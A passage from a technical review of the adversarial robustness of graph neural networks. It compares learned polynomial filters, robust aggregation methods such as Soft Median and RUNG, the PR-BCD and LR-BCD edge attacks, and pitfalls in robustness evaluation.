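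ChebNetII and GPRGNN can express the same filters, apart from the self-loops, but adversarially trained ChebNetII was less robust than GPRGNN in most of the tests by Gosch and colleagues. Evidently, training doesn't always find a safe filter, even when the model can express one. The training settings also differed. ChebNetII was trained with 80% of the features and half of the propagation matrix's entries randomly dropped, while GPRGNN had a dropout rate of 20% in its neural network and none on the graph.

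### What GPRGNN learned

To compare coefficients between models, Gosch and colleagues made γ_0 positive and scaled the absolute values to add up to 1. Neither step loses generality, since the logits can absorb the changes in sign and scale.

Ordinary training on a homophilic graph gives a low-pass filter, often one with a long reach. Chien and colleagues found that the coefficients grew with distance on strongly homophilic artificial graphs and followed a similar pattern on Cora. After adversarial training with only a global budget, γ_0 and γ_2 dominated instead on Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, while γ_4 was smaller but still contributed and the odd coefficients fell almost to zero. Gosch and colleagues plotted the filters for Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML, which changed from low-pass to high-pass.

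They point out that such coefficients resemble those Chien and colleagues found on graphs whose edges carry little information about the classes. One example is Actor, a graph of film actors, where γ_0 was the largest coefficient and a plain neural network beat most graph models. An attacker with no limit on the changes at each node creates much the same situation, because it may give a node more false neighbours than real ones.

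When the attacker also had to obey a local budget, GPRGNN kept its general low-pass shape but let through more of the spectrum. The illustrative coefficients (0.5, 0, 0.5) give such a filter. It passes the smoothest pattern in full and keeps at least half of every other pattern, while APPNP at its usual settings keeps only a tenth of a pattern with λ = 0. A wider filter also relies more on each node's own features. The diagonal of the matrix T holds the weight that each node gives its own logits, and the average of that diagonal equals the average of g(λ) over all the eigenvalues. Raising the filter at high frequencies without lowering it elsewhere therefore raises this average weight.

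Gosch and colleagues illustrate the difference on the Karate Club graph, a social network of 34 club members. They drew each connection with a thickness proportional to its entry in T. The connections almost disappeared after adversarial training with only a global budget, but remained visible when training also used a local budget. The model trained with only a global budget is very robust to edge changes, but it achieves this by giving up most of what the graph could add to a plain neural network.

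### Why the even terms survive

Training under a global budget produced much the same rule that EvenNet imposes by design. Gosch and colleagues explain the surviving even terms as mainly a node's own information. A signal can go to a neighbour and back in two steps, and in four it can make that trip twice or return from a node two steps away. It can return after an odd number of steps only if it passes through a self-loop or goes around a cycle of odd length, such as a triangle.

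However, GPRGNN uses self-loops, which weaken this explanation. The table shows how much of the weight returns to the starting node in a graph where every node has three neighbours and no cycle has fewer than five nodes.

| Share returned to the node | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-loops | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.19 |
| With self-loops | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

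Without self-loops, clearly more weight returns to a node after an even number of steps than after an odd number, although two-thirds of the two-step weight still goes to other nodes. With self-loops, this pattern disappears, but two steps still return more than one if a node's neighbours have few edges of their own. In the four-node graph with one hostile edge, t gets back 0.44 of the weight after two steps and 0.25 after one. A false neighbour also has its greatest influence on t at one step, which also favours a small γ_1 in training.

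The high-pass shape raises another difficulty. Both λ² and λ⁴ are largest for the smoothest pattern, so positive γ_2 and γ_4 would produce a low-pass filter. If the odd coefficients are close to zero and the filter is high-pass, γ_2 and γ_4 must be negative on balance. The even terms would then subtract some of the node's own information along with its neighbours'. The filter's reliance on the node itself comes mostly from γ_0.

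### The conflict with stability theory

According to the theory of Gama and colleagues, a stable filter should be flat at high frequencies. Gosch and colleagues note that, contrary to this theory, the filter GPRGNN learned under a local budget is more robust than the ordinarily trained one even though it is less integral Lipschitz.

The filter with coefficients (0.5, 0, 0.5) is a small example of how this can happen. Over the range of eigenvalues on Cora, its integral Lipschitz constant is 0.75, compared with 0.30 for ordinary APPNP, so the theory rates it as less stable. Yet it protected t better than APPNP when the attacker added one edge in the four-node graph. Like the polynomial bound, the constant covers the worst possible signal, not t's actual margin.

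The theory is also a poor guide to added edges. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019), a shorter account of the same results, uses the example of a dilation, which multiplies every edge weight by the same factor and adds no edges. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the damage, so a filter that doesn't meet its condition may still be safe.

*Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a trade-off between stability and the ability to tell sharp patterns apart, for which a linear filter needs a larger constant C. A plain network has a constant of zero, but it ignores the graph. Gama and colleagues sought an output that changes little, whereas adversarial training aims for correct classes under attack, so a somewhat steeper filter can be worthwhile even though it is less stable. A high-pass filter can also meet the stability condition. With coefficients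 of (0.9, 0, −0.1), its constant is only 0.15, because its largest term, γ_0, does not depend on the edges.

More recent theory helps explain why a filter's shape alone does not determine its robustness. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) studies the expected change in the output instead of the worst case. This expected change depends on both how an edge change alters the filter and the second moments of the signals, which describe how large the values at each node tend to be and how they vary together. A large change in the filter has little effect on the expected output if it affects only combinations of values that rarely occur. Adversarial training adjusts the logits and the coefficients together, so it may find a filter that looks unstable in general but works well with the logits it receives. Gosch and colleagues did not test this possibility.

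### Whether other models are flexible enough

One might object that GCN is flexible too, since each layer has its own trainable weights. Gosch and colleagues accept that stacking fixed layers might allow similar flexibility, but say they prefer a learned polynomial partly because people can interpret it.

The formulas give a stronger reply. Without the ReLU, a two-layer GCN's filter is λ² whatever its weights, and adding a third layer makes it λ³ rather than a mixture of λ, λ² and λ³. The ReLU allows more variety because it can switch hidden values on and off at different nodes, but every signal still passes through S in every layer. GCN therefore has no equivalent of γ_0 and cannot rely on a node's own features alone. The experiments support this reply only for shallow models, because Gosch and colleagues used two GCN layers on most graphs and three on OGB arXiv, a large citation graph.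 A GCN with shortcuts around its layers would be a better test of the objection.

GAT learns its neighbour weights rather than using a fixed filter, but after adversarial training it did better than GCN against some attacks and worse against others. Trainable propagation may help only if it allows the right adjustments, such as giving a node's own features a direct path.

Evidence from graph transformers, a different family of models in which every node can draw on every other node, supports the general idea. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to one of these models, Graphormer, and to GCN. The models had to recognise fake news from graphs of retweets, and the attacker could attach users taken from other graphs. Graphormer learns a number for each distance between nodes and adds it to the score that sets how much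 one node draws on another. This number resembles a γ_k, except that the score also depends on the nodes' features. Graphormer was one of the most fragile models after ordinary training, but after adversarial training it was far more robust than GCN, which hardly improved.

Foth and colleagues see this as support for the 2023 explanation. The support is indirect, because Graphormer differs from GCN in much more than its propagation, and the task was to classify whole graphs. It is also not independent confirmation, because three of the five authors worked on the earlier paper.

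More flexibility does not always make a model more robust. On OGB arXiv, which has about 169,000 nodes, adversarially trained APPNP was more robust than GPRGNN when the attacker could change 5% or 10% of the edges. Gosch and colleagues suggest that this graph's different structure is responsible. It is also unclear whether a model must learn its filter under attack or only needs a suitable one. Freezing the coefficients that GPRGNN learned and training a new model around them would test this, as would giving APPNP a larger restart probability.

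Learned filters can also hold up well without adversarial training. In *Convex--Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks*, GCN lost 23.8% of its clean accuracy on PubMed when DICE changed 20% of the edges, while the learned filters BernNet and JacobiConv lost 7.9% and 7.7%. The results on WikiCS follow the same pattern. But DICE is not an adaptive attack. When attacks were computed on the model itself, GPRGNN with ordinary training was only a few points ahead of GCN in most of the tests by Gosch and colleagues on Citeseer and PubMed.

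Even those attacks may miss the most harmful changes because, like the attacks used in training, they follow gradients. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvA* that a defence against such attacks may merely hide useful gradients from the attacker. Their attack needs no gradients. It starts with many random sets of edge changes, keeps those that lower accuracy most, and repeatedly recombines and alters them. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

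A better search for attacks would do little harm to a GPRGNN that puts almost all its weight on γ_0, because edges barely affect its output. It could do more harm to the model trained under a local budget, which still relies on each node's neighbours. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training raised GPRGNN's certified accuracy under both kinds of budget, and the certificate does not depend on gradients. However, it relies on randomised smoothing, so it covers the majority vote over randomly perturbed inputs, not the single prediction that an attacker would normally face.

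## The view that weighted averaging is the weakness

Adversarial training can change GPRGNN's coefficients, but the output is still a weighted sum of the nodes' logits, as in APPNP. A rival view is that the weighted sum itself is the weakness. If an inserted edge gives an adversarial node weight w in the target's prediction, the target's margin falls in proportion to that node's score, without limit, and a better filter only reduces w.

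In the four-node graph, the target t and its two neighbours each have a margin of 1. If the attached node x has a margin of −c and a weight of w in t's output, t's new margin is (1 − w) − wc, which reaches zero at c = (1 − w)/w. With row-normalised weights, that happens at c = 3 for one step of S, 4.3 for S², 4.4 for APPNP with α = 0.1, and 9.7 for GPRGNN with coefficients of (0.5, 0, 0.5). Each rule misclassifies t once c is large enough. GCN's ReLU doesn't prevent this, because it leaves large positive values unchanged.

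### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that someone has to replace to move the result arbitrarily far. The numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a mean and a median of 1.0. Replacing 1.2 with −100 moves the mean to −19.24 but the median only to 0.9. Replacing 1.1 as well moves the median to 0.8, and replacing a third number moves it to −100. The breakdown point is therefore 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. As the list grows, the breakdown point falls towards zero for the mean and towards one half, the best possible value, for the median.

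Edge attacks mostly add values instead of replacing them, so a median withstands them as long as the genuine values outnumber the false ones. A node of degree d starts with d + 1 genuine values, including its own from the self-loop. If a local budget limits the attacker to changing at most half as many edges as the node has, false neighbours never make up more than a third of the total. Without that budget, two false edges are enough to match the genuine values of a node with one neighbour.

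### Soft Median

Geisler and colleagues built a defence on this idea in 2021. Their Soft Median replaces the weighted sum in each layer with a calculation that still allows training by gradients:

1. Take the median of each coordinate separately over the vectors of the node and its neighbours. This gives a central point.
2. Measure the distance c_v from each vector to that point.
3. Turn the distances into weights with softmax(−c_v / (T√d)), where d is the number of coordinates and T is a temperature.
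4. Multiply these by the original edge weights, rescale them so that their total is unchanged, and add up the weighted vectors.

A temperature near zero selects the single vector closest to the centre, and a very high temperature gives GCN's ordinary sum. Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is one half at any finite temperature.

Applied to the margins in the four-node graph with T = 1, Soft Median gives x a weight of only 0.006 and leaves t with a margin of 0.976, whereas a plain average leaves it with 0. A neighbour with a less extreme margin does more harm. If x had a margin of 0 instead of −3, its weight would be 0.109 and t's margin would drop to 0.891. An attacker who knows the rule will therefore look for nodes with only moderately low margins, but no choice of x can lower t's margin by more than about 0.11.

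The median of two values is their mean, which is a problem in citation graphs where many nodes have one neighbour. Geisler and colleagues paired Soft Median with PageRank diffusion, which probably helps for this reason. The model replaces the adjacency matrix with personalised PageRank weights and keeps only the largest before aggregating. Gosch and colleagues tested this version, called Soft Median GDC (graph diffusion convolution), with a restart probability of 0.15, the 64 largest weights and T = 0.2.

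The diffusion alone could account for some of the benefit. Its effect can be separated from that of robust averaging in PPRGo, a scalable relative of APPNP that computes PageRank weights first and then combines the logits in a single step. Geisler and colleagues attacked Cora-ML with PR-BCD, changing 10% of the edges. GCN scored 64.5%, ordinary PPRGo 70.0%, and PPRGo with Soft Median 77.0%, though Soft Median lowered the score on the clean graph by half a point. The robust average thus added seven points with the same PageRank weights. However, this was a transfer attack computed on GCN, and such attacks tend to make defences look stronger than they are.

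The attacks by Gosch and colleagues were adaptive. They trained Soft Median GDC without adversarial training and compared it with an ordinary GCN.

| Soft Median's gain over GCN, points | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | +0.9 | +9.5 | +16.2 | +9.3 | +14.6 |
| Cora | −2.9 | +6.6 | +14.8 | +5.9 | +10.4 |
| Cora-ML | −0.8 | +10.7 | +17.0 | +7.7 | +17.4 |

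On Citeseer under LR-BCD, Soft Median's accuracy was 64.2% at 10% and 61.5% at 25%, compared with 54.7% and 45.3% for GCN. Soft Median also did better on certificates based on randomised smoothing, with 62% of Citeseer's test nodes both correctly classified and provably safe against three added edges, compared with 44% for an ordinarily trained GPRGNN and 2% for GCN. But on Cora, the ordinarily trained GPRGNN nearly matched Soft Median under attack. It beat GCN by 8.5 and 13.8 points under LR-BCD and by two points on the clean graph.

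Soft Median seems to help most on very large graphs. Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes in Products, a graph of 2.4 million items, with a budget of half the target's degree. About 90% of the attacks succeeded on undefended models, compared with 1% on PPRGo with Soft Median. On a citation graph of 111 million papers, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, Soft Median cut the success rate from about 90% to 30%.

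### RUNG and the bias of earlier robust averages

While genuine numbers were in the majority, the median in the five-number example stayed far from −100, but it still fell from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.8. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) attribute the collapse of earlier robust averages under large attacks to this kind of bias. They designed their model, RUNG, to remove it.

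They treat aggregation as a minimisation problem. The model looks for new vectors f_i that minimise

the sum over edges of ρ(y_ij) + λ × the sum over nodes of ‖f_i − h_i‖²,

where h_i holds node i's own logits and y_ij is the distance between the vectors of two linked nodes, each divided by the square root of its degree. The first part draws linked nodes together, and the second keeps each node close to its own logits. With ρ(y) = y², the solution steps are exactly those of APPNP with α = λ/(1 + λ), and λ = 0 gives a GCN step without weights or ReLU. With ρ(y) = y, the result behaves like a median. Hou and colleagues argue that Soft Median and two other defences, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, all approximate this second case, which would explain why the three performed so similarly in their tests.

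RUNG uses ρ(y) = y − y²/(2γ) up to a threshold γ and a constant beyond it. The slope of ρ is the pull that a neighbour exerts:

| Pull of a neighbour at distance | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (APPNP, GCN) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Plain distance (median-like) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RUNG, γ = 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Under the plain distance, every false neighbour pulls equally hard regardless of how far away it is, so the pulls add up as the attacker inserts more edges. Soft Median fits this description only loosely, because its weights shrink exponentially with distance and a remote neighbour has hardly any pull. However, the median from which it measures distances still drifts.

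RUNG recalculates the edge weights at each of its ten steps, in proportion to 1/y − 1/γ, and drops any edge whose distance y exceeds γ. A node that loses all its edges keeps its own logits. Hou and colleagues found that RUNG nearly always worked best at a setting equivalent to α = 0.1, APPNP's usual value. The two models also share an overall design, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the average. The table gives accuracy under adaptive evasion attacks with only a global budget.

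| Accuracy, % | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, 10% | Cora-ML, 40% | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, 10% | Citeseer, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 69.6 | 48.4 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 41.2 |
| APPNP | 86.3 | 69.7 | 49.0 | 75.3 | 60.7 | 41.2 |
| EvenNet | 84.8 | 70.7 | 54.7 | 74.6 | 62.0 | 47.4 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 58.1 | 74.6 | 64.4 | 51.9 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 75.7 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 65.3 |
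| Plain network | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |

APPNP did no better than GCN, but changing APPNP's averaging method added 6 to 24 points. EvenNet, which has a learned filter but still outputs a weighted sum, gained much less. The tests did not include GPRGNN. At the 40% budget, RUNG only matched the plain network on Cora-ML and fell below it on Citeseer, so the graph no longer improved its predictions. On OGB arXiv, with 10% of the edges changed, RUNG scored 61.2%, Soft Median 50.1% and APPNP 42.2%.

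RUNG's advantage was largest when the attacker targeted single nodes in Cora-ML. With as many changes as the target had edges, RUNG classified 70.7% of the targets correctly, Soft Median 46.7% and APPNP 14.0%. With twice as many changes, Soft Median fell to 8.7%, as expected when false neighbours outnumber genuine ones, but RUNG fell only to 69.3%. How much a neighbour counts in RUNG depends on its distance from the node itself, so false neighbours cannot determine the result by numbers alone. The plain network still did better than RUNG on these targets, at 72.6%.

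The propagation rule still matters. When Hou and colleagues put the same robust weights into a GCN, accuracy on Cora-ML dropped from 75.7% to 71.0% at the 10% budget and from 65.1% to 56.5% at 40%. They explain that GCN transforms the features between propagation steps, so two nodes that look suspiciously different in one layer may look alike in the next. APPNP's propagation only smooths the logits, which keeps such differences visible. In these tests, APPNP's design did not protect it by itself, but it made a robust average more effective.

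The same pruning may hide useful gradients from an attacker, because small changes to an edge with zero weight have almost no effect. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warned of this danger. Hou and colleagues also tried attacks computed on every other model in their comparison, and all were weaker than the direct attack on RUNG. Hidden gradients are therefore less likely to explain RUNG's results, though a search without gradients would be a stricter test.

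### Is the average really to blame?

The breakdown point assumes an attacker who can supply any number, whereas an edge attacker is limited to the graph's existing nodes, whose logits the trained network has already fixed. The attack therefore depends on whether any available node's logits favor the wrong class strongly enough to cross the threshold, such as c = 9.7 for the illustrative GPRGNN. Training can raise that threshold or make the logits less extreme while keeping the weighted sum. Geisler and colleagues themselves caution that the best possible breakdown point does not prove a model robust against attacks.

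The argument is stronger when the attacker can add new nodes and choose their features. Hou and colleagues let an attacker insert 100 nodes into Citeseer. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 25.2% for APPNP, from 74.8% to 38.9% for Soft Median, and from 75.7% to 51.1% for RUNG. Robust averaging helped considerably, but RUNG still lost almost 25 percentage points.

Robust averages can also discard useful information. Suppose a node's five neighbours have margins of −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 2.0 and 2.4. The mean, 0.8, gives the correct class, but the median is −0.1 because the three nearly neutral neighbours outnumber the two informative ones. RUNG has a related problem on heterophilic graphs, where large differences between neighbours may be normal and useful. GPRGNN can use these differences through negative coefficients, whereas RUNG may prune the edges. Hou and colleagues tested mainly homophilic graphs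 and left heterophilic ones to future work. Even on Cora, a lower γ made RUNG more robust to large attacks but could reduce its accuracy on the clean graph.

The extra computation is a smaller objection. Both methods scale with the number of edges much as GCN does, but they also compute medians or distances. Geisler and colleagues had to use a smaller hidden layer to fit Soft Median GDC into memory on Products, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that RUNG could be more efficient.

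The most direct evidence against the view is that adversarially trained GPRGNN, whose output is still a weighted sum, beat Soft Median on all three citation graphs where Gosch and colleagues compared them. A model with a low breakdown point can therefore still withstand these attacks well. But the comparison favoured GPRGNN, which had both adversarial training and self-training, while Soft Median had neither. Self-training alone raised GPRGNN's gain over GCN on Citeseer to 13.2 and 18.4 points under LR-BCD, already more than Soft Median's 9.5 and 16.2.

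The two remedies can be combined. When Hou and colleagues trained RUNG adversarially, its accuracy on Cora-ML rose from 75.7% to 79.9% at the 10% budget and from 65.1% to 69.1% at 40%, with almost no loss on the clean graph. However, we can't use these results to rank RUNG against adversarially trained GPRGNN, because Gosch and colleagues used different data splits and attacks. These differences can matter a lot. For example, with a global budget of 10% on Citeseer, Soft Median beat GCN by 9.3 points in one paper and by only 3.5 in the other.

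## What a fair robustness test requires

Gaps like the one between the two Soft Median results on Citeseer can come from the test rather than the model. Before comparing GCN, APPNP and GPRGNN, we need to know how well the attacker searched for harmful changes, what data the model was trained on, how many edges could change at one node, and whether the original label was still correct after the attack.

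### Attacks computed on the model under test

An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because another attack might do more damage. Transfer attacks are often weak because they are designed to exploit the weaknesses of a different model.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested with an adaptive attack. Most had been tested on a graph altered to attack GCN or a linear version of it. Mujkanovic and colleagues picked seven defences before running any experiments, one for each main strategy and usually the most cited. They tuned each one, and GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. Then they designed an attack for each.

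They scored attacks on the whole graph by plotting a model's accuracy against the number of changed edges. The score is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a plain neural network, up to the point where the two meet. A score of 0 means the model does no better than the plain network, and 1 means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average. Under attacks on the whole graph, almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

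SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified approximation to filter out false edges, was the worst case. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker changed 5% of the edges after training. Evasion attacks computed on the other models had left it with scores of 0.25 to 0.30, but the attack computed on SVD-GCN itself left it with 0.02. That attack added edges to nodes with about 20 links, where added edges survive the filter, whereas attacks on GCN mostly targeted nodes with about two.

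Soft Median held up better, but its apparent advantage still depended on the kind of attack:

| Score on Cora-ML | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, attack computed on GCN | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Soft Median, attack computed on GCN | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Soft Median, attack computed on Soft Median | 0.29 | 0.12 |

Soft Median seems almost twice as robust as GCN against evasion when tested with the transfer attack. An attack aimed at Soft Median itself removes more than half of that lead under evasion and all of it under poisoning.

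Real attackers may rarely know the model they are attacking, so attacks transferred from other models matter for security, as Mujkanovic and colleagues accept. They published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but a defence that passes may still fail against an attacker who learns how it works. In 15 of their 16 comparisons, no transferred attack did more damage than the attack computed on the model itself. The exception was GCN under poisoning, where an attack computed on a defence called ProGNN was slightly stronger.

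Adapting an attack can take from half an hour to several days, depending on the defence. GCN, APPNP and GPRGNN need no special work, because their outputs change smoothly with the weight of each edge and an attacker can follow the gradient. Adapting an attack to Soft Median GDC is harder, because it keeps only the largest PageRank weights at each node, and a discarded edge has no gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues switched this filter off while searching for an attack and back on for the final test. Gosch and colleagues made every part of Soft Median differentiable except this filter, so their attack may have missed some harmful edges. If so, their tests overstated Soft Median's robustness, though adversarially trained GPRGNN still outperformed it.

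### How PR-BCD searches for edges

PR-BCD, which stands for projected randomized block coordinate descent, is the attack that Geisler and colleagues introduced along with Soft Median. Its main purpose is to save memory. OGB arXiv has about 14 billion pairs of nodes, and an attack that stored a number for every pair would need terabytes. PR-BCD works on a small random selection at a time:

1. Draw a random block of node pairs and give each a flip value of 0. A value of 1 means a complete flip. In between, the model sees a fractional edge. At a value of 0.3, a missing edge counts as an edge of weight 0.3 and an existing edge as one of weight 0.7.
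2. Run the model on this partly changed graph, compute how the loss depends on each flip value in the block, and move the values in the direction that hurts the model most.
3. Project the values back onto the budget, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is no larger than the number of changes the attacker may make.
4. Keep the promising pairs, replace at least the weaker half of the block with new random pairs, and return to step 2.
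5. At the end, treat each value as a probability and draw a set of complete flips that fits the budget.

The projection in step 3 subtracts the same amount from every value, then moves any result outside the range to the nearest limit. Suppose the budget is 2 and the values after an update are 1.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.2 gives 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1. The last becomes 0, and the sum is 2.

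Gosch and colleagues ran 400 rounds with blocks of 500,000 pairs, or three million on OGB arXiv, then 100 rounds without new pairs. Three million is about 0.02% of that graph's pairs, so the attack never examines most of them. Geisler and colleagues found that block size made little difference on small graphs but more on large ones.

The loss that an attack maximises matters as much as its search method. Many earlier attacks used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the model already misclassifies a node and gives its correct class a probability of 0.01. Lowering this to 0.001 raises the cross-entropy by 2.3 but causes no new mistake. Lowering another node's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 causes a new mistake but raises the cross-entropy by only 0.2. An attacker who follows this loss therefore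 wastes changes on nodes that are already misclassified. A loss based on the hyperbolic tangent of the margin instead rises by about 0.4 for the second node and barely changes for the first. Geisler and colleagues report that better losses can double the strength of an attack.

An adaptive PR-BCD attack can still miss the worst changes, because the best fractional graph may not lead to the best set of complete flips. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found more damaging sets of flips with a gradient-free search.

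### Remembering the clean graph

In the transductive setting, the model sees the whole graph during training, including the test nodes and their edges, and only the test labels are hidden. An evasion attacker then changes some edges of this same graph. Gosch and colleagues point out that a trivial method passes such a test perfectly:

1. Train any model on the clean graph.
2. Store a copy of that graph.
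3. When someone supplies a changed graph, discard it and classify the nodes from the stored copy.

The attacker's changes never reach a model that uses a stored copy of the clean graph, so its error under attack equals its error on the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues also proved that no other method can do better. Because the attacker may choose to change nothing, a model's error under attack is never lower than its clean error. The lowest clean error that any model can reach is therefore also a lower bound on error under attack. Storing the graph and using the most accurate model reaches this bound, which exactly solves the problem that adversarial training can only solve approximately.

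But this method is useless in practice, because the stored copy of the graph has no edges for papers added later, and the method ignores legitimate changes as well as malicious ones. If a graph never changed legitimately, its owner could classify every node once and save the results instead of running the model again.

A neural network can learn something very similar without storing a graph, as Gosch and colleagues showed with GPRGNN on Cora. They used self-training, in which a first model labelled all the unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes. They then trained GPRGNN on these labels while an attacker could change as many edges as the whole graph contains. With so many false edges, the graph hardly helped in matching the labels, so GPRGNN learned which label went with which node's features.

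The result looks like almost perfect robustness. On Cora, GPRGNN scored 82.0% on the clean graph, 81.8% after PR-BCD changed 5% of the edges, and 81.4% after it changed as many edges as the graph has. The most damaging of the four attacks tried on Cora, a simpler one that flips one edge at a time, still left accuracy at 80.6%. With as many changes as the graph has edges, PR-BCD lowered accuracy only from 81.8% to 81.5% on Cora-ML and from 71.8% to 71.4% on Citeseer.

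The clean accuracy is too high for a model that hardly uses the edges. Such a model should score about as well as a plain network, which reached only 59% to 65% on Cora in the poisoning tests by Lei and Zhu and their colleagues. The extra accuracy came from the first model, which had used the test nodes' clean edges and passed on the results through its predicted labels. GPRGNN had memorised answers for particular papers, which would not help it classify a new one.

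The flaw also distorts comparisons between models. GCN's accuracy fell rapidly in the same experiment because the model had to use the edges. A transductive evasion test can therefore favour GPRGNN over GCN for reasons unrelated to resisting attacks on new data.

Earlier work on adversarial training for graphs had this problem. Gosch and colleagues list eight such papers, all transductive. They re-examined a 2019 method by Xu and colleagues and found that most of its benefit for GCN on Cora came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to self-training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make GCN less robust.

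An inductive split removes the flaw by keeping the test nodes and their edges out of training. Gosch and colleagues set aside 10% of the nodes for testing on most graphs, along with 20 nodes per class for validation. They trained on the rest and added the test nodes back only for evaluation. Self-training is then harmless, because the first model can label only nodes in the training graph. A model could still memorise the edges between training nodes and undo any changes to them, but it cannot have memorised the genuine edges of a test node.

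Poisoning tests don't need an inductive split for this reason, since the model never sees a clean copy to remember.

### Limits at each node

Without local limits, even a small global budget can give many nodes more false neighbours than real ones. Gosch and colleagues count 798 changes as 5% of Cora-ML's edges, and that number is 140 times the average degree. Three false neighbours are enough to outnumber the real ones of a node with two edges, so 798 additions can do this to 266 such nodes. If every false edge joins two of these nodes, each addition counts twice and the number rises to 532, almost a fifth of the graph.

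Studies that target a single node rarely change many more edges than that node has, but attacks on the whole graph have had no such limit. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a self-trained GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD, most of the nodes whose predictions changed had received more edge changes than they had edges.

Gosch and colleagues therefore developed LR-BCD, a locally constrained version of PR-BCD that differs only in the projection. An exact projection that respects a separate limit at every node takes a lot of computation, so LR-BCD goes through the proposed flips from the highest value to the lowest. It accepts a flip if the global budget and the local budgets at both ends allow it.

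Suppose the global budget is 3 and each node's local budget is half its degree, rounded down. Nodes a, b, c, d and e have degrees 4, 2, 3, 1 and 5, so their local budgets are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 2. The attacker has five possible new edges:

| New edge | Value | Budget left at each end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 0.9 | 2 and 1 | accept |
| b–c | 0.8 | 0 and 1 | skip |
| a–d | 0.7 | 1 and 0 | skip |
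| a–c | 0.6 | 1 and 1 | accept |
| a–e | 0.5 | 0 and 2 | skip |

The attacker adds two edges and cannot use the third change. With only a global budget, the attacker would make the three changes with the best values, which would give b and d as many false neighbours as real ones.

This greedy rule can miss a better combination. Suppose u, v, w and x each have a budget of one. If u–v has a value of 1.0, while u–w and v–x have 0.9 each, the rule takes u–v and blocks the other two, which are worth 1.8 together. Gosch and colleagues support the rule by showing that LR-BCD is about as strong as PR-BCD when they remove the local limits. But greedy choices go wrong because local limits conflict, so this test gives little evidence of how much damage LR-BCD misses when the limits apply.

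Choosing the limits also takes judgement. Gosch and colleagues lowered them to a quarter of a node's degree on OGB arXiv, and they acknowledge that there is no clear method for setting them. Nodes with one edge are fully protected under LR-BCD, which partly explains a good score, so it helps to see results for both attacks.

### When the right answer changes

If an attacker replaces most of a node's neighbours, the model's original answer may no longer be correct. Researchers can usually see that a slightly altered image of a cat still looks like a cat, but they can't check a large graph by eye.

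Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied this with synthetic graphs. A computer assigns each node to one of two classes at random, draws its features from a bell curve centred on a value for that class, and links it to nodes in its own class with one probability and to nodes in the other class with another. Because the researchers know these rules, they can calculate a new node's most likely class from its features and edges before and after an attack, which gives them a reference answer in each case.

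When Gosch and colleagues fitted such a model to Cora, the probability of a link was 0.63% within a class and 0.15% between classes. Each neighbour of known class therefore multiplies the odds for its own class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. If a new node has two neighbours in class A, the edges favour A by 4.2², about 18 to 1. If an attacker adds three neighbours from class B, the edges favour B by 4.2 to 1, and B is now the more likely class unless the node's features favour A by more than that. An attacker limited to half the node's degree could add only one neighbour from B, and the edges would still favour A by 4.2 to 1.

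Suppose a model's prediction matches the reference answer on the clean graph, and the graph is then attacked. If only the prediction changes, the model has made an adversarial mistake. If only the reference answer changes, the model is over-robust, which an ordinary robustness test counts as a success.

A model that gives every node the same class has no adversarial examples, because no attack can change its prediction. However, it is over-robust wherever the reference answer changes.

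In the synthetic graphs, the usual budgets allowed many changes that altered the reference answer for most nodes. Every graph neural network in the study was over-robust, and over-robustness made up a considerable part of the robustness that a conventional test would report. The models were also vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues saw similar patterns on real graphs, though they had no exact reference answer there. They reduced over-robustness by also spreading the known labels of training nodes along the edges, with no loss of accuracy or adversarial robustness. They also proved that, for a newly added node, a model can in principle be as accurate as possible while avoiding both over-robustness and adversarial errors.

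Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on the application. A fraudster who links to many honest accounts is still a fraudster, and a bank would want its model to keep the original answer. The reference classifier treats every edge as genuine. But a model's only inputs are the features and the edges, so it would have to give the same answer to an honest account with identical ones, and that answer would usually be wrong. Over-robustness therefore causes more errors when a graph undergoes more genuine changes.

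### How to read a robustness table

These questions catch most of the problems:

- Did the testers compute the attack on the model in the table, including any defence, and report the strongest of several attempts?
- In an evasion test, did they keep the test nodes out of training?
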